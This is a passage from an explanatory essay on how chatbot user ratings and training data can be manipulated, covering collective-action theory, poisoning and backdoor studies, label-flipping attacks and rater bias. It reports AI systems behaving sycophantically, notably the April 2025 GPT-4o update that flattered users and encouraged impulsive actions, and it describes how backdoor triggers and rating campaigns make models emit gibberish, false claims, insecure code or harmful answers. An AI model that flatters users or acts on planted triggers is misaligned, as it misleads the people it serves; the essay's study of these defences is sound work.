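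Let α be the group's share of the data and ξ the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. Success, S, is the chance that the classifier gives the desired label to a random new item once someone adds the signal to it. Hardt and colleagues revised their treatment of imperfect classifiers in 2024, correcting an error in it. For a classifier that always picks the most common label for each input, *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the result as

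S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

For any input with the signal, the group's label can lose only if everyone else combined supplied at least as many examples of that input as the group did. The others' examples with the signal make up (1 − α)ξ of all the data, so the group's examples on losing inputs can make up at most that much. Dividing by α, the group's share of all the data, gives the largest possible failure rate.

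In the shoe example, the thousand hostile ratings are about 0.1% of the total, so (1 − α) / α is about 1,000. The 200 competing ratings are 0.02% of the honest ones, so ξ is 0.0002. The product is 0.2, so the group is guaranteed at least 80% success. If every question about the shoe looked identical to the classifier, the thousand hostile ratings would outnumber the 200 competing ones and the group would always succeed. The guarantee is only 80% because wording varies, and honest ratings might outnumber hostile ones on some versions of the question.

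The total number of users cancels out of this calculation. With m hostile ratings and c competing ones, the formula becomes

S ≥ 1 − c / m

If the product grows to ten million honest ratings and still has only 200 on the shoe, the guarantee remains 80%. If the ratings on the shoe also increase tenfold, to 2,000, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Growth therefore protects a subject only as far as it brings more ratings on that subject. Even then, the group might still succeed, because the formula gives only a minimum.

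To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to list people's computing skills from their résumés on a freelancing platform. The group inserted a rare dash every 20 words in its résumés and changed their skill labels. It gained consistent control over the model's output with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés.

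Randomly changing some of the other labels made success easier because those labels then competed less strongly. The spacing of the dashes hardly mattered. Groups had less influence over models trained for fewer passes over the data, so a provider that tunes only lightly on user feedback may be harder to steer than the theorem suggests.

The group also found it harder to succeed when members could change the text but not the labels. It then had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. This made the model include the skill in its list, but didn't reliably make it the top choice. The theorem describes a classifier and does not cover chatbot users, who cannot write the answers they rate.

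*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) replaces the single guarantee with a separate calculation for each form the signal can take. The group must be larger to succeed with a form that outsiders strongly associate with another label. As the group grows, it succeeds with one form after another, so its guaranteed success rises in steps. On a chatbot, a campaign might succeed on one phrasing of a question while honest ratings still protect another.

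Gauthier and colleagues also found, using synthetic data, that a large group has an advantage over a small one that makes up the same share of users, because its members can pool more data and estimate more accurately which strategy will work. They conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action, the opposite of what the dilution argument predicts.

Some training methods weaken such groups. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) examines differentially private training, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model by capping each example's influence on a training step and then adding random noise. In theory and in experiments with neural networks, this reduced what a group of a given size could achieve, though a group could still succeed under fairly strict privacy settings. Stronger privacy also makes the model less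 useful.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in a setting closer to a consumer product, using an industrial-scale model that suggests songs to continue a playlist. Adding one song to a random sample of the playlists in the training data made the model recommend that song more often. Changing a single playlist had little effect, so the influence came from coordinating changes across playlists, as it would in a campaign of ratings.

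### Traffic maps and search suggestions

Live traffic maps have a similar weakness, because only the people travelling on a road provide data about it. Hardt and colleagues mention people who created bots to influence a navigation service that relies on user reports. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert claimed to have made Google Maps show a traffic jam by moving 99 phones slowly along a street in Berlin. If his account is accurate, the service's many users elsewhere gave no protection, because their phones provided no data about that street.

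A traffic map is only loosely comparable to a chatbot. The map has to respond to a few phones within minutes, or it would miss real jams, and a false jam disappears once the phones leave. A chatbot's provider can wait for more ratings before training, but a change made in training remains until later training removes it. Search suggestions could have the same weakness as the map if they depend on recent searches, because an uncommon phrase would have few honest searches to outweigh a campaign.

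### How much harm a rare subject can do

Defenders of dilution can accept all this and reply that a subject with few ratings has few readers. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They do not expect backdoors triggered by rare inputs to affect many people, and worry instead about failures that mainly affect small groups, such as people wearing a certain ethnic dress. Repeating the shoe campaign on a thousand subjects would also take a million hostile ratings, as many as all the honest users gave.

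The reply is weaker for chatbots because so few readers leave a rating. If users rate between 0.1% and 0.6% of answers, as on Meta AI and Cider Chat, 200 ratings represent between 33,000 and 200,000 answers. A shoe company might pay for a thousand ratings to influence that many people. For questions about the dose of an unusual medicine, misleading even a few hundred readers would cause serious harm.

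A subject can also become popular after the campaign. Before a shoe goes on sale, hardly anyone asks about it, so a few dozen ratings might shape what the model says. On launch day, the model would give that answer to many people, and honest ratings could correct it only after the next update.

In other cases, the attacker can put the rare input in front of the public. Hardly any stop signs have a blue hat above them, so honest drivers' data would contain few examples to offset the false ones. But if an attacker fixes a blue hat above a stop sign at a busy junction, every passing car that uses the model can encounter it.

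## The case that a shared bias survives averaging

In both arguments so far, honest ratings protect the model, and the dispute is over whether there are enough of them. A further objection is that honest raters can share a bias, and collecting more of their ratings doesn't remove it.

### Random error and bias

Suppose a runner asks whether it is fine to train on a sore knee, and adds that it probably is. One answer agrees and another advises caution. Assume the two are equally good, so users who judged only the advice would split evenly. Real users also enjoy agreement, and 55% pick the answer that agrees, which is a shared bias of 5 percentage points.

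A provider that estimates the quality of the answers from n such choices is exposed to this bias and also to random error. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value:

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Here b is the bias and σ is the spread of individual choices, which is about 50 points when people split roughly evenly between two options. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

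| Number of choices | b² | σ²/n | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 7.1 points |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 0.0025 | 5.0 points |

With 100 choices, the usual margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the provider can see that the true split might be even. With a million choices, the margin is 0.1 points, and the provider will confidently conclude that the agreeable answer is better.

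Training can greatly amplify this slight preference. Under the DPO formula, a 55% preference requires β × (g(A) − g(B)) to equal about 0.2. If β is 0.1, the gap in gains must be 2, which multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer over the other by about seven. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would now give the agreeable one 88% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a bias shared by raters affects reward models. It assumes unlimited ratings, which eliminate random error, and finds that the bias still passes into the reward. Light training makes the model agree with mistaken users more often if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to cause this. The effect is small when the original model almost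 always gives the same kind of answer, because training has little variety to select from.

They also measured how often real reward models have this fault. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken opinion, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

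Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because a rater who shares a mistake in the prompt will prefer an answer that repeats it. Users who click a chatbot's thumbs buttons are always rating answers to their own prompts.

### Errors that raters share for a while

Averaging works best when raters err independently. In practice, everyone who rates answers in the same week sees the same buttons and the same news, and these can push their judgements in a common direction. If ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, n ratings carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

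effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.01 between ratings, a million ratings are worth about 100 independent ones. The first 10,000 are already worth 99, so the other 990,000 add almost nothing. However many people rate, the typical error never falls below about 5 points.

Collecting ratings over a longer period can reduce a shared error when adding more users cannot. If the error changes from week to week, ten weeks of ratings are worth about 1,000 independent ones. A permanent preference for answers that agree with the user does not average out in this way.

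*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions may bias many annotators at once, and that standard agreement checks would then miss the bias because the annotators would agree with one another. A company that discarded outliers might even remove the few unaffected annotators.

### People who choose to rate

Bias can also come from who responds. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the error in a sample average:

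error = d × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that responds, σ is again the spread of opinions, and d is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether that person responds. In a properly random sample, d is close to zero, but it may not be when people decide whether to respond.

Meng estimated the correlation d from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. It was about −0.005 for Donald Trump's support, meaning his voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400. The survey's results fell further outside their stated margins of error in states with more voters.

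Chatbot users respond at even lower rates. Suppose half of all answers satisfy the user and d is 0.005. If users rate 0.1% of answers, the rate of hearts on Meta AI, measured satisfaction is off by about 8 percentage points, and the ratings are about as accurate as a random sample of 40. At Cider Chat's rate of 0.6%, the error is about 3 points, and the equivalent random sample is about 240. The total number of users makes no difference as long as these rates stay the same.

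When only one answer in a thousand gets a rating, even a correlation of 0.005 means that satisfied users are almost 40% more likely to leave one than dissatisfied users. The 0.005 comes from an election survey, and the true value for a chatbot could be higher or lower.

The error would nearly vanish if almost everyone responded. But according to *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion of US vaccination data, even a small bias in collection is very hard to overcome when a sample is large but does not cover nearly the whole population.

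Meng's formula assumes that people report their opinions truthfully, and he says the problem is much harder when they do not. Even truthful ratings of a chatbot can mislead, because a user can like an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, ordinary users' ratings probably helped make ChatGPT worse. OpenAI was preparing a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Besides the weakening of the main reward signal already described, OpenAI believes the clicks themselves probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

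Before release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on tests did not explicitly look for it and no release evaluation measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

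The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored it for two days and by Sunday had decided its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours.

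In OpenAI's explanation, the clicks at fault came from people using the product normally, not from an attacker. The A/B test drew on the same population. Choosing test users at random prevents enthusiasts from volunteering for the new model, but it doesn't remove a preference that most users share. A test with a hundred times as many people would have given OpenAI more confidence in the same misleading result.

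User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem, since it was among the signals the company watched over the weekend. OpenAI does not say what users reported or whether they used the thumbs buttons. In its first post about the update, it blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys one flattering answer may be tired of flattery after a weekend.

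How much the ratings contributed is unknown. OpenAI presented its account as an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Neither post compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Whether people rate agreement more highly

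In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

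Participants rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that sided with them. The same replies made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, so the better-rated advice was arguably worse. However, the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so they cannot separate a liking for agreement from a dislike of criticism.

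Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and, for comparison, an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions. One group of 200 people discussed public policy with one of these versions, and another 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

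People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. In a separate test, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. People thus marked down the most reliable version and did not distinguish the ordinary one from one that gave way almost completely. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could have missed small differences.

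In a much larger experiment, people slightly disliked extra flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or share money, usually after talking to a chatbot. On five-point scales, participants rated a more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The share who wanted to use the same chatbot again was 1.5 percentage points lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

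These effects are tiny, but they count against the idea that users will always reward more flattery. But the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was inclined to do. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models close to the level of validation users like best.

The subject of the conversation may matter too. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. People deciding how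 to invest may care more about information than about being understood. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery could have stronger effects on decisions that involve people's identity or pride.

Data that developers use for training contain a similar but uneven preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three public collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own prompts. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. In Community Alignment, people in five countries were asked to choose among four answers.

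| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 55% in the sore knee example lies between these figures. The measured rates overstate the bias, however, because an answer that agrees with a user who is right is good advice, and raters often preferred agreement most strongly in such cases.

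The collections differ most when the user is wrong. On mistaken claims about morality or relationships, more agreeable answers had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, a 3-point advantage in HH-RLHF and a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Raters' preference for agreement therefore depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a product's own feedback. Its result fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, although the collections differ in many other ways.

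Thumbs data from a deployed product offer similar evidence. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Sycophantic validation was the most common cause of the risk to users' beliefs.

### Pushing in the direction of an existing bias

An attacker who wants what raters already favour should need fewer hostile ratings. Suppose a million honest users have chosen between the two answers about the sore knee, and an attacker wants to bring the agreeable one to 60%. This takes 250,000 hostile ratings if honest users split evenly, but only 125,000 if 55% of them already favour the agreeable answer. In that second case, an attacker promoting the cautious answer would need 375,000 to push the agreeable one down to 40%.

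A shared bias reduces the number of hostile ratings needed only because it brings the answer closer to the attacker's goal. Each hostile rating has slightly less effect on an answer that is already popular. The reduction matters most near a threshold. If a company adopted whichever style won 56% of choices, the bias would cut the number of hostile choices needed from about 136,000 to about 23,000. The campaign would also be harder to detect, since its clicks would resemble those of ordinary users.

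The advantage is limited to aims that match the bias. Shapira and colleagues point out that a preference for agreement rewards opposite answers to users with opposite opinions, so it does not favour any one brand or party. A shoe company would benefit only if users already believed its claims. But it could spread a rumour that its shoe prevents injuries. Runners who repeated the rumour to a chatbot might then sincerely reward the chatbot for agreeing, without the company having to submit any ratings.

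This reasoning is still a prediction, because Shapira and colleagues do not model an attacker and the experiments on agreeable answers did not add hostile ratings to a biased pool. Gauthier and colleagues' work on collective action supports it indirectly. They found that a group needed more members when outsiders strongly associated its signal with a different label.

### Correcting the bias with other signals

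Defenders of user feedback can reply that a taste for agreement is a design fault. A provider that knows about the bias can correct it with other training signals, and the number of users has little to do with it. Shapira and colleagues derive one such correction:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

The penalty applies only when the user is mistaken. The paper calculates the value of λ that just stops training from making the model more sycophantic, and proves that this changes the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. The paper does not test the correction in training, but it cites a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. The method requires software that can reliably recognise agreement, which is difficult when a model agrees by implication or by leaving out an objection. The model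 may also learn to exploit the software's mistakes during training.

Providers can also collect better ratings. Community Alignment shows that different raters and a different task can produce data with almost no preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that agreement is not rewarded mainly when users need correcting. Meng's analysis also supports giving a small, carefully drawn sample far more weight than its size would suggest. For a chatbot, that could mean trusting a few thousand judgements from randomly selected users over millions of voluntary clicks.

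Replacing people with AI judges may bring the bias back in another form. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model using judges instructed to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained using judges instructed to play those values down. They had searched for values likely to cause this, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

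The GPT-4o episode partly supports the defenders' reply. By OpenAI's account, another reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until the update weakened it, so a correction was possible and had been working. The company also rolled back the update within days. But it had not measured sycophancy before release, and users in its A/B test favoured the faulty model. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but they could still miss a bias that OpenAI has not thought to measure.

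## Whether the number or the share of hostile ratings decides

Suppose a product and its honest ratings grow tenfold. If how far the model moves depends on the share of ratings that are hostile, as it does in a plain average, an attacker needs ten times as many ratings to have the same effect. If it depends on the number of hostile ratings, the attacker needs no more than before.

A large product is much harder to attack if the share of hostile ratings decides than if the number does. ChatGPT receives an estimated 2.5 to 15 million ratings a day, so an attacker who needed one percent of them would have to submit 25,000 to 150,000, which would take a well-organised campaign. If a few hundred were enough regardless of the total, five people could submit them in an afternoon.

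### 250 poisoned documents

The strongest evidence that the number decides, rather than the share, comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of mostly public web pages. An attacker can publish poisoned documents, written to plant a backdoor, and hope they end up in the collection. Earlier researchers assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that is roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

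Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

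The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured it by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered a rise of 50 a success, and with 250 documents the rise exceeded 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the hostile share fell about twentyfold without weakening the attack.

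Larger models learn more from each example, so their size might have offset the extra clean text. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack's success was still similar. They then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added a trigger meant to make it switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share varied from 0.1% to 5%.

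Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to user feedback, because fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The language-switching backdoor gave the same result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's public service. It needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

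They fitted a formula to these last results, in which n is the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned examples:

success = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

Dataset size matters only slightly here. To keep success at 80%, the attacker needs about 17% more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and about 35% more when it grows from 1,000 to a billion. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data, and according to the paper, other formulas would fit the data just as well.

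### Nothing competed with the trigger

The triggers in these experiments do not occur in ordinary text, so every training example that contained one came from the attacker. No clean example showed the model what should normally follow a trigger. Adding more clean text therefore did not counteract the backdoor, just as adding ratings of recipes would not dilute a campaign of hostile ratings about shoes.

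Hardt and colleagues' theorem on collective action predicts that a group without competition succeeds however small its share. The results for 250 or more documents fit that prediction, but 100 documents were not enough, even though the theorem sets no minimum. The model apparently needs a certain number of examples to learn a pattern, even if nothing contradicts it.

The Llama experiment had a related limit. Its training data consisted of harmless questions with answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with the trigger and an answer. Souly and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding only harmless questions, and they always kept the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. The refusals are the clean examples most relevant to the backdoor, so the experiment can't show whether a hundred times as many of them would have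 stopped it.

A small test in the paper's appendix suggests that relevant examples have a strong effect. Two GPT-3.5 Turbo models had learned to switch to German after training on 10,000 examples each, of which 90 were poisoned for one model and 180 for the other. The researchers then trained both models on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these were enough to reduce the backdoor's success below 30%, although nearly 10,000 ordinary examples had failed to prevent the backdoor. The same training reduced success almost to zero on Pythia.

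Unrelated clean data also weakened the backdoors when it followed the poisoned data. The Pythia backdoor slowly faded over at least 1,700 further training steps. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. A provider that regularly updates its model could benefit from the same effect if the manipulation campaign stops and later updates start from the affected model.

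Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

### The MIT experiments with ratings

A chatbot user has less power over a model than someone who publishes web pages, because the user cannot write the text the model trains on. Hillel and colleagues examined whether ratings alone are enough to manipulate a model, in a study first posted in July 2025 and later revised and retitled. They used two open models with 7 billion parameters, and their main results are for one of them, Zephyr.

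The model would rarely make the desired false claim on its own, so the attacker words the request so that it does about half the time. The attacker then rewards the false replies and marks down the correct ones. If the model already made the claim every time, this training would change little. Zephyr included the false claim in 68% of its replies, sometimes with other text around it. Qwen, the other 7-billion-parameter model, made the claim in 47% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 43%.

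The researchers built training sets to imitate logs of such conversations and mixed in a public preference dataset to represent ordinary users. They mostly trained with KTO, the method for single ratings. In the standard run, 200 of the 2,000 examples were hostile.

One set of claims concerned an invented animal. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement over the correct one in 5% of two-option tests. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the test question. Its score on a short general-knowledge test stayed around 60%, so a provider that checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

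An experiment with false financial news tested more clearly whether the number or the share of hostile examples matters. The model chose false headlines 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% after the standard run, which used 200 hostile examples, 10% of the total. Hillel and colleagues then used 100 hostile examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, which reduced the hostile share to about 1%. The model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of hostile examples.

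The high starting rate makes this result harder to interpret. The paper argues that it makes the attack look weaker than it is, because the hostile ratings had to add to an already noisy result. But hostile ratings may also shift a model more easily when it is already uncertain.

### Weaker effects on ordinary answers

Users seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, most of the effect disappeared:

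| Behaviour and test | Hostile examples | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, two options | 200 of 2,000 | Chosen in 53% of tests |
| Insecure code, open task | 200 of 2,000 | Present in 60% of answers |
| Invented animal or false news, open question | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Model returned to its earlier answers |
| False claims, open question | 5,000 of 10,000 | Present in 16% of answers |

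Even when half of the data was hostile, five in six answers did not contain the false claim. The researchers call this last run preliminary and expect that even more hostile ratings would eventually succeed. But no real product would have a hostile share that large, and needing many thousands of hostile ratings is very different from needing a hundred.

One likely reason for the gap is that a two-option test measures only how probable one statement is relative to another. Going from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds of the false statement by about 35. If the model originally made the claim in one of every 10,000 open answers, multiplying those odds by 35 would raise the rate to only about one in 285.

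Insecure code was different because the model could already write it. The attack favoured a common setting that turns off a security check, so the ratings only had to make the model use that setting more often. Hillel and colleagues likewise suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model has learned than to replace it with new knowledge. If so, a shoe company would find it easier to get its brand recommended ahead of similar ones than to get the chatbot to invent a medical benefit. But the experiments did not test product recommendations.

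The attack was also much weaker under DPO, the direct method that learns from pairs of answers. For the same data about the invented animal, the paper reports 11% on two-option tests and 5% on open questions, but doesn't make clear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model. The paper calls the effects of DPO and KTO comparable, but KTO gave 51% to 65% on the two-option tests, so the choice of training method evidently made a large difference.

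### Theory of how many ratings an attacker needs

Hillel and colleagues propose that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share because hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings push it in unrelated directions and so cannot cancel the hostile ones. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure the directions. A researcher could do so by comparing the gradients from hostile and ordinary ratings during training.

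Mathematical work on simpler models helps explain what would follow if they are right. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing set of honest ones. In their version of reward-model training, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. The attacker wants training to end at a chosen list of weights, w. At that point, the honest ratings and a penalty on large weights exert a combined pull, G, away from w. The attack they construct uses this many comparisons, rounded up:

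hostile comparisons = |w · G| / 0.278

One well-chosen comparison can contribute at most 0.278 against the pull. The total number of honest ratings affects the formula only through G.

If the honest ratings are unrelated to the attacker's aim, only the penalty counteracts the attack. The attacker then needs the same number of comparisons whether the provider has a thousand honest ratings or a million. At the other extreme, every honest rating opposes the attacker's aim as strongly as possible. If w has length 1 and the penalty has strength 1, the paper's upper limit in that case is about 7.2 hostile comparisons per honest one, or 7.2 million against a million. Under this theory, either the number or the share of hostile ratings can decide, depending on how many honest ratings compete with the campaign.

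Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, overstate the earlier work by Nika and colleagues when they summarise it as showing that the attacker's requirement grows in proportion to the original dataset. The upper limits do grow in this way, but they show how many comparisons are enough, and a cleverer attack might need fewer. Nika and colleagues derive a minimum only for DPO. The formula subtracts the number of honest comparisons, so with a large honest dataset the result is negative and of no use to a provider. Their analysis also has no experiments, and it assumes the attacker knows the whole system and can find answers with any desired features, neither of which is true of chatbot users.

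Yang and colleagues do obtain a useful minimum, for an attacker who reverses existing comparisons. They assume DPO on a simple model that, again, scores answers by a weighted sum of features:

reversals needed ≥ (size of the pull − permitted error) / 2β

The pull is the one the existing data exerts at the attacker's target, and β is the constant that sets how closely DPO keeps the model to the frozen copy. Suppose 200 users all prefer answer A to answer B, and an attacker wants the model to learn nothing from them. If A and B differ as much as the model's features allow, each choice exerts a pull of β. The total is then 200β, and the attacker must reverse at least 100 choices, which is exactly enough to produce a tie. Adding a million recipe ratings would not change that number if they exert no pull on this question.

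The same paper shows why a narrow campaign is efficient. The combined effect of 100 equally strong reversals is 100 times that of a single one if they all push the model in the same direction, but only 10 times if they push in perpendicular directions. Ratings about one shoe probably resemble the first case, and scattered vandalism the second.

The paper's tests on real preference data were very small, with reversals of 7 of 50 comparisons and 10 of 401. The researchers also made sure that an attack was possible by choosing which comparisons to reverse and using the result as the attacker's target. They then checked whether their algorithms could find the same comparisons. The tests show that an attacker can work out which labels to change, but they don't show that every behaviour an attacker might want would take so few changes.

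### Cheaper ways to reverse labels

An attacker with a working plan can sometimes get the same result with fewer changes. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, take any existing attack and search for the smallest set of reversed labels that would train the same reward model. Their attacker is a dishonest annotator who can change which answer is marked as better, but not the answers themselves.

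An attack can achieve the same effect with fewer changes if the redundant ones are removed. Suppose the reward model has only one feature, which records whether an answer names a certain brand, and an attack reverses 200 comparisons in favour of the brand and 100 against it. Only the difference affects the reward model, so reversing 100 in favour would have the same effect with a third of the changes.

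Kusaka and colleagues find that an attacker can reduce the number of hostile ratings needed the most when the reward model has few features relative to the number of comparisons. A growing dataset can therefore help the attacker, because it contains more comparisons with similar features and offers more ways to produce the same change. But the total number of hostile ratings needed does not necessarily fall as the dataset grows, because the attacker still has to outweigh honest ratings on the same subject. The theory also assumes that the attacker can adjust the probability of each verdict continuously, which would require many annotators per comparison.

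These attackers see the whole dataset and choose the comparisons that matter most. An insider at a labelling company might be able to do that, but a chatbot user can rate only their own conversations. Reversing a label is also about twice as effective as adding one, since it removes an honest vote as well as adding a hostile one. A campaign run through thumbs buttons would therefore probably need more hostile ratings than calculated.

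### When a reward model stands in between

Early experiments suggested that a separate reward model makes an attack harder. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a trigger in a reward model's training comparisons. The reward model was noticeably distorted when 0.5% of the comparisons were hostile, but the backdoor carried over reliably to the main model only at about 5%.

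Supplying 5% of a large product's feedback would take an enormous campaign, but this figure doesn't show that the share matters rather than the number. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only percentages. If the same experiment had used ten times as much clean data, the required share might have dropped to 0.5%.

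A reward model could plausibly weaken a campaign, because it can only reinforce behaviour that the main model produces during training. If the training prompts include no questions about running shoes, a distorted score for a certain shoe may never affect the main model. But a reward model can also amplify a campaign, because a few hundred hostile ratings could influence training on thousands of shoe questions that no hostile rater saw.

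Nika and colleagues reach a different conclusion in their theoretical work. The further the attacker's target is from the original model, the more resistant DPO becomes compared with training through a reward model, because DPO tends to stay close to the original model. But this comparison is between a lower bound for DPO and an upper bound for reward-model training, and it is informative only when the honest dataset is small or the target is very far away.

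The evidence does not establish which approach is safer. The MIT study found a large difference between the two direct methods it tested, but it did not test a reward model. Its results may therefore not apply to a product such as Meta's chatbot, which used one.

### Learning rate, batch size and sampling

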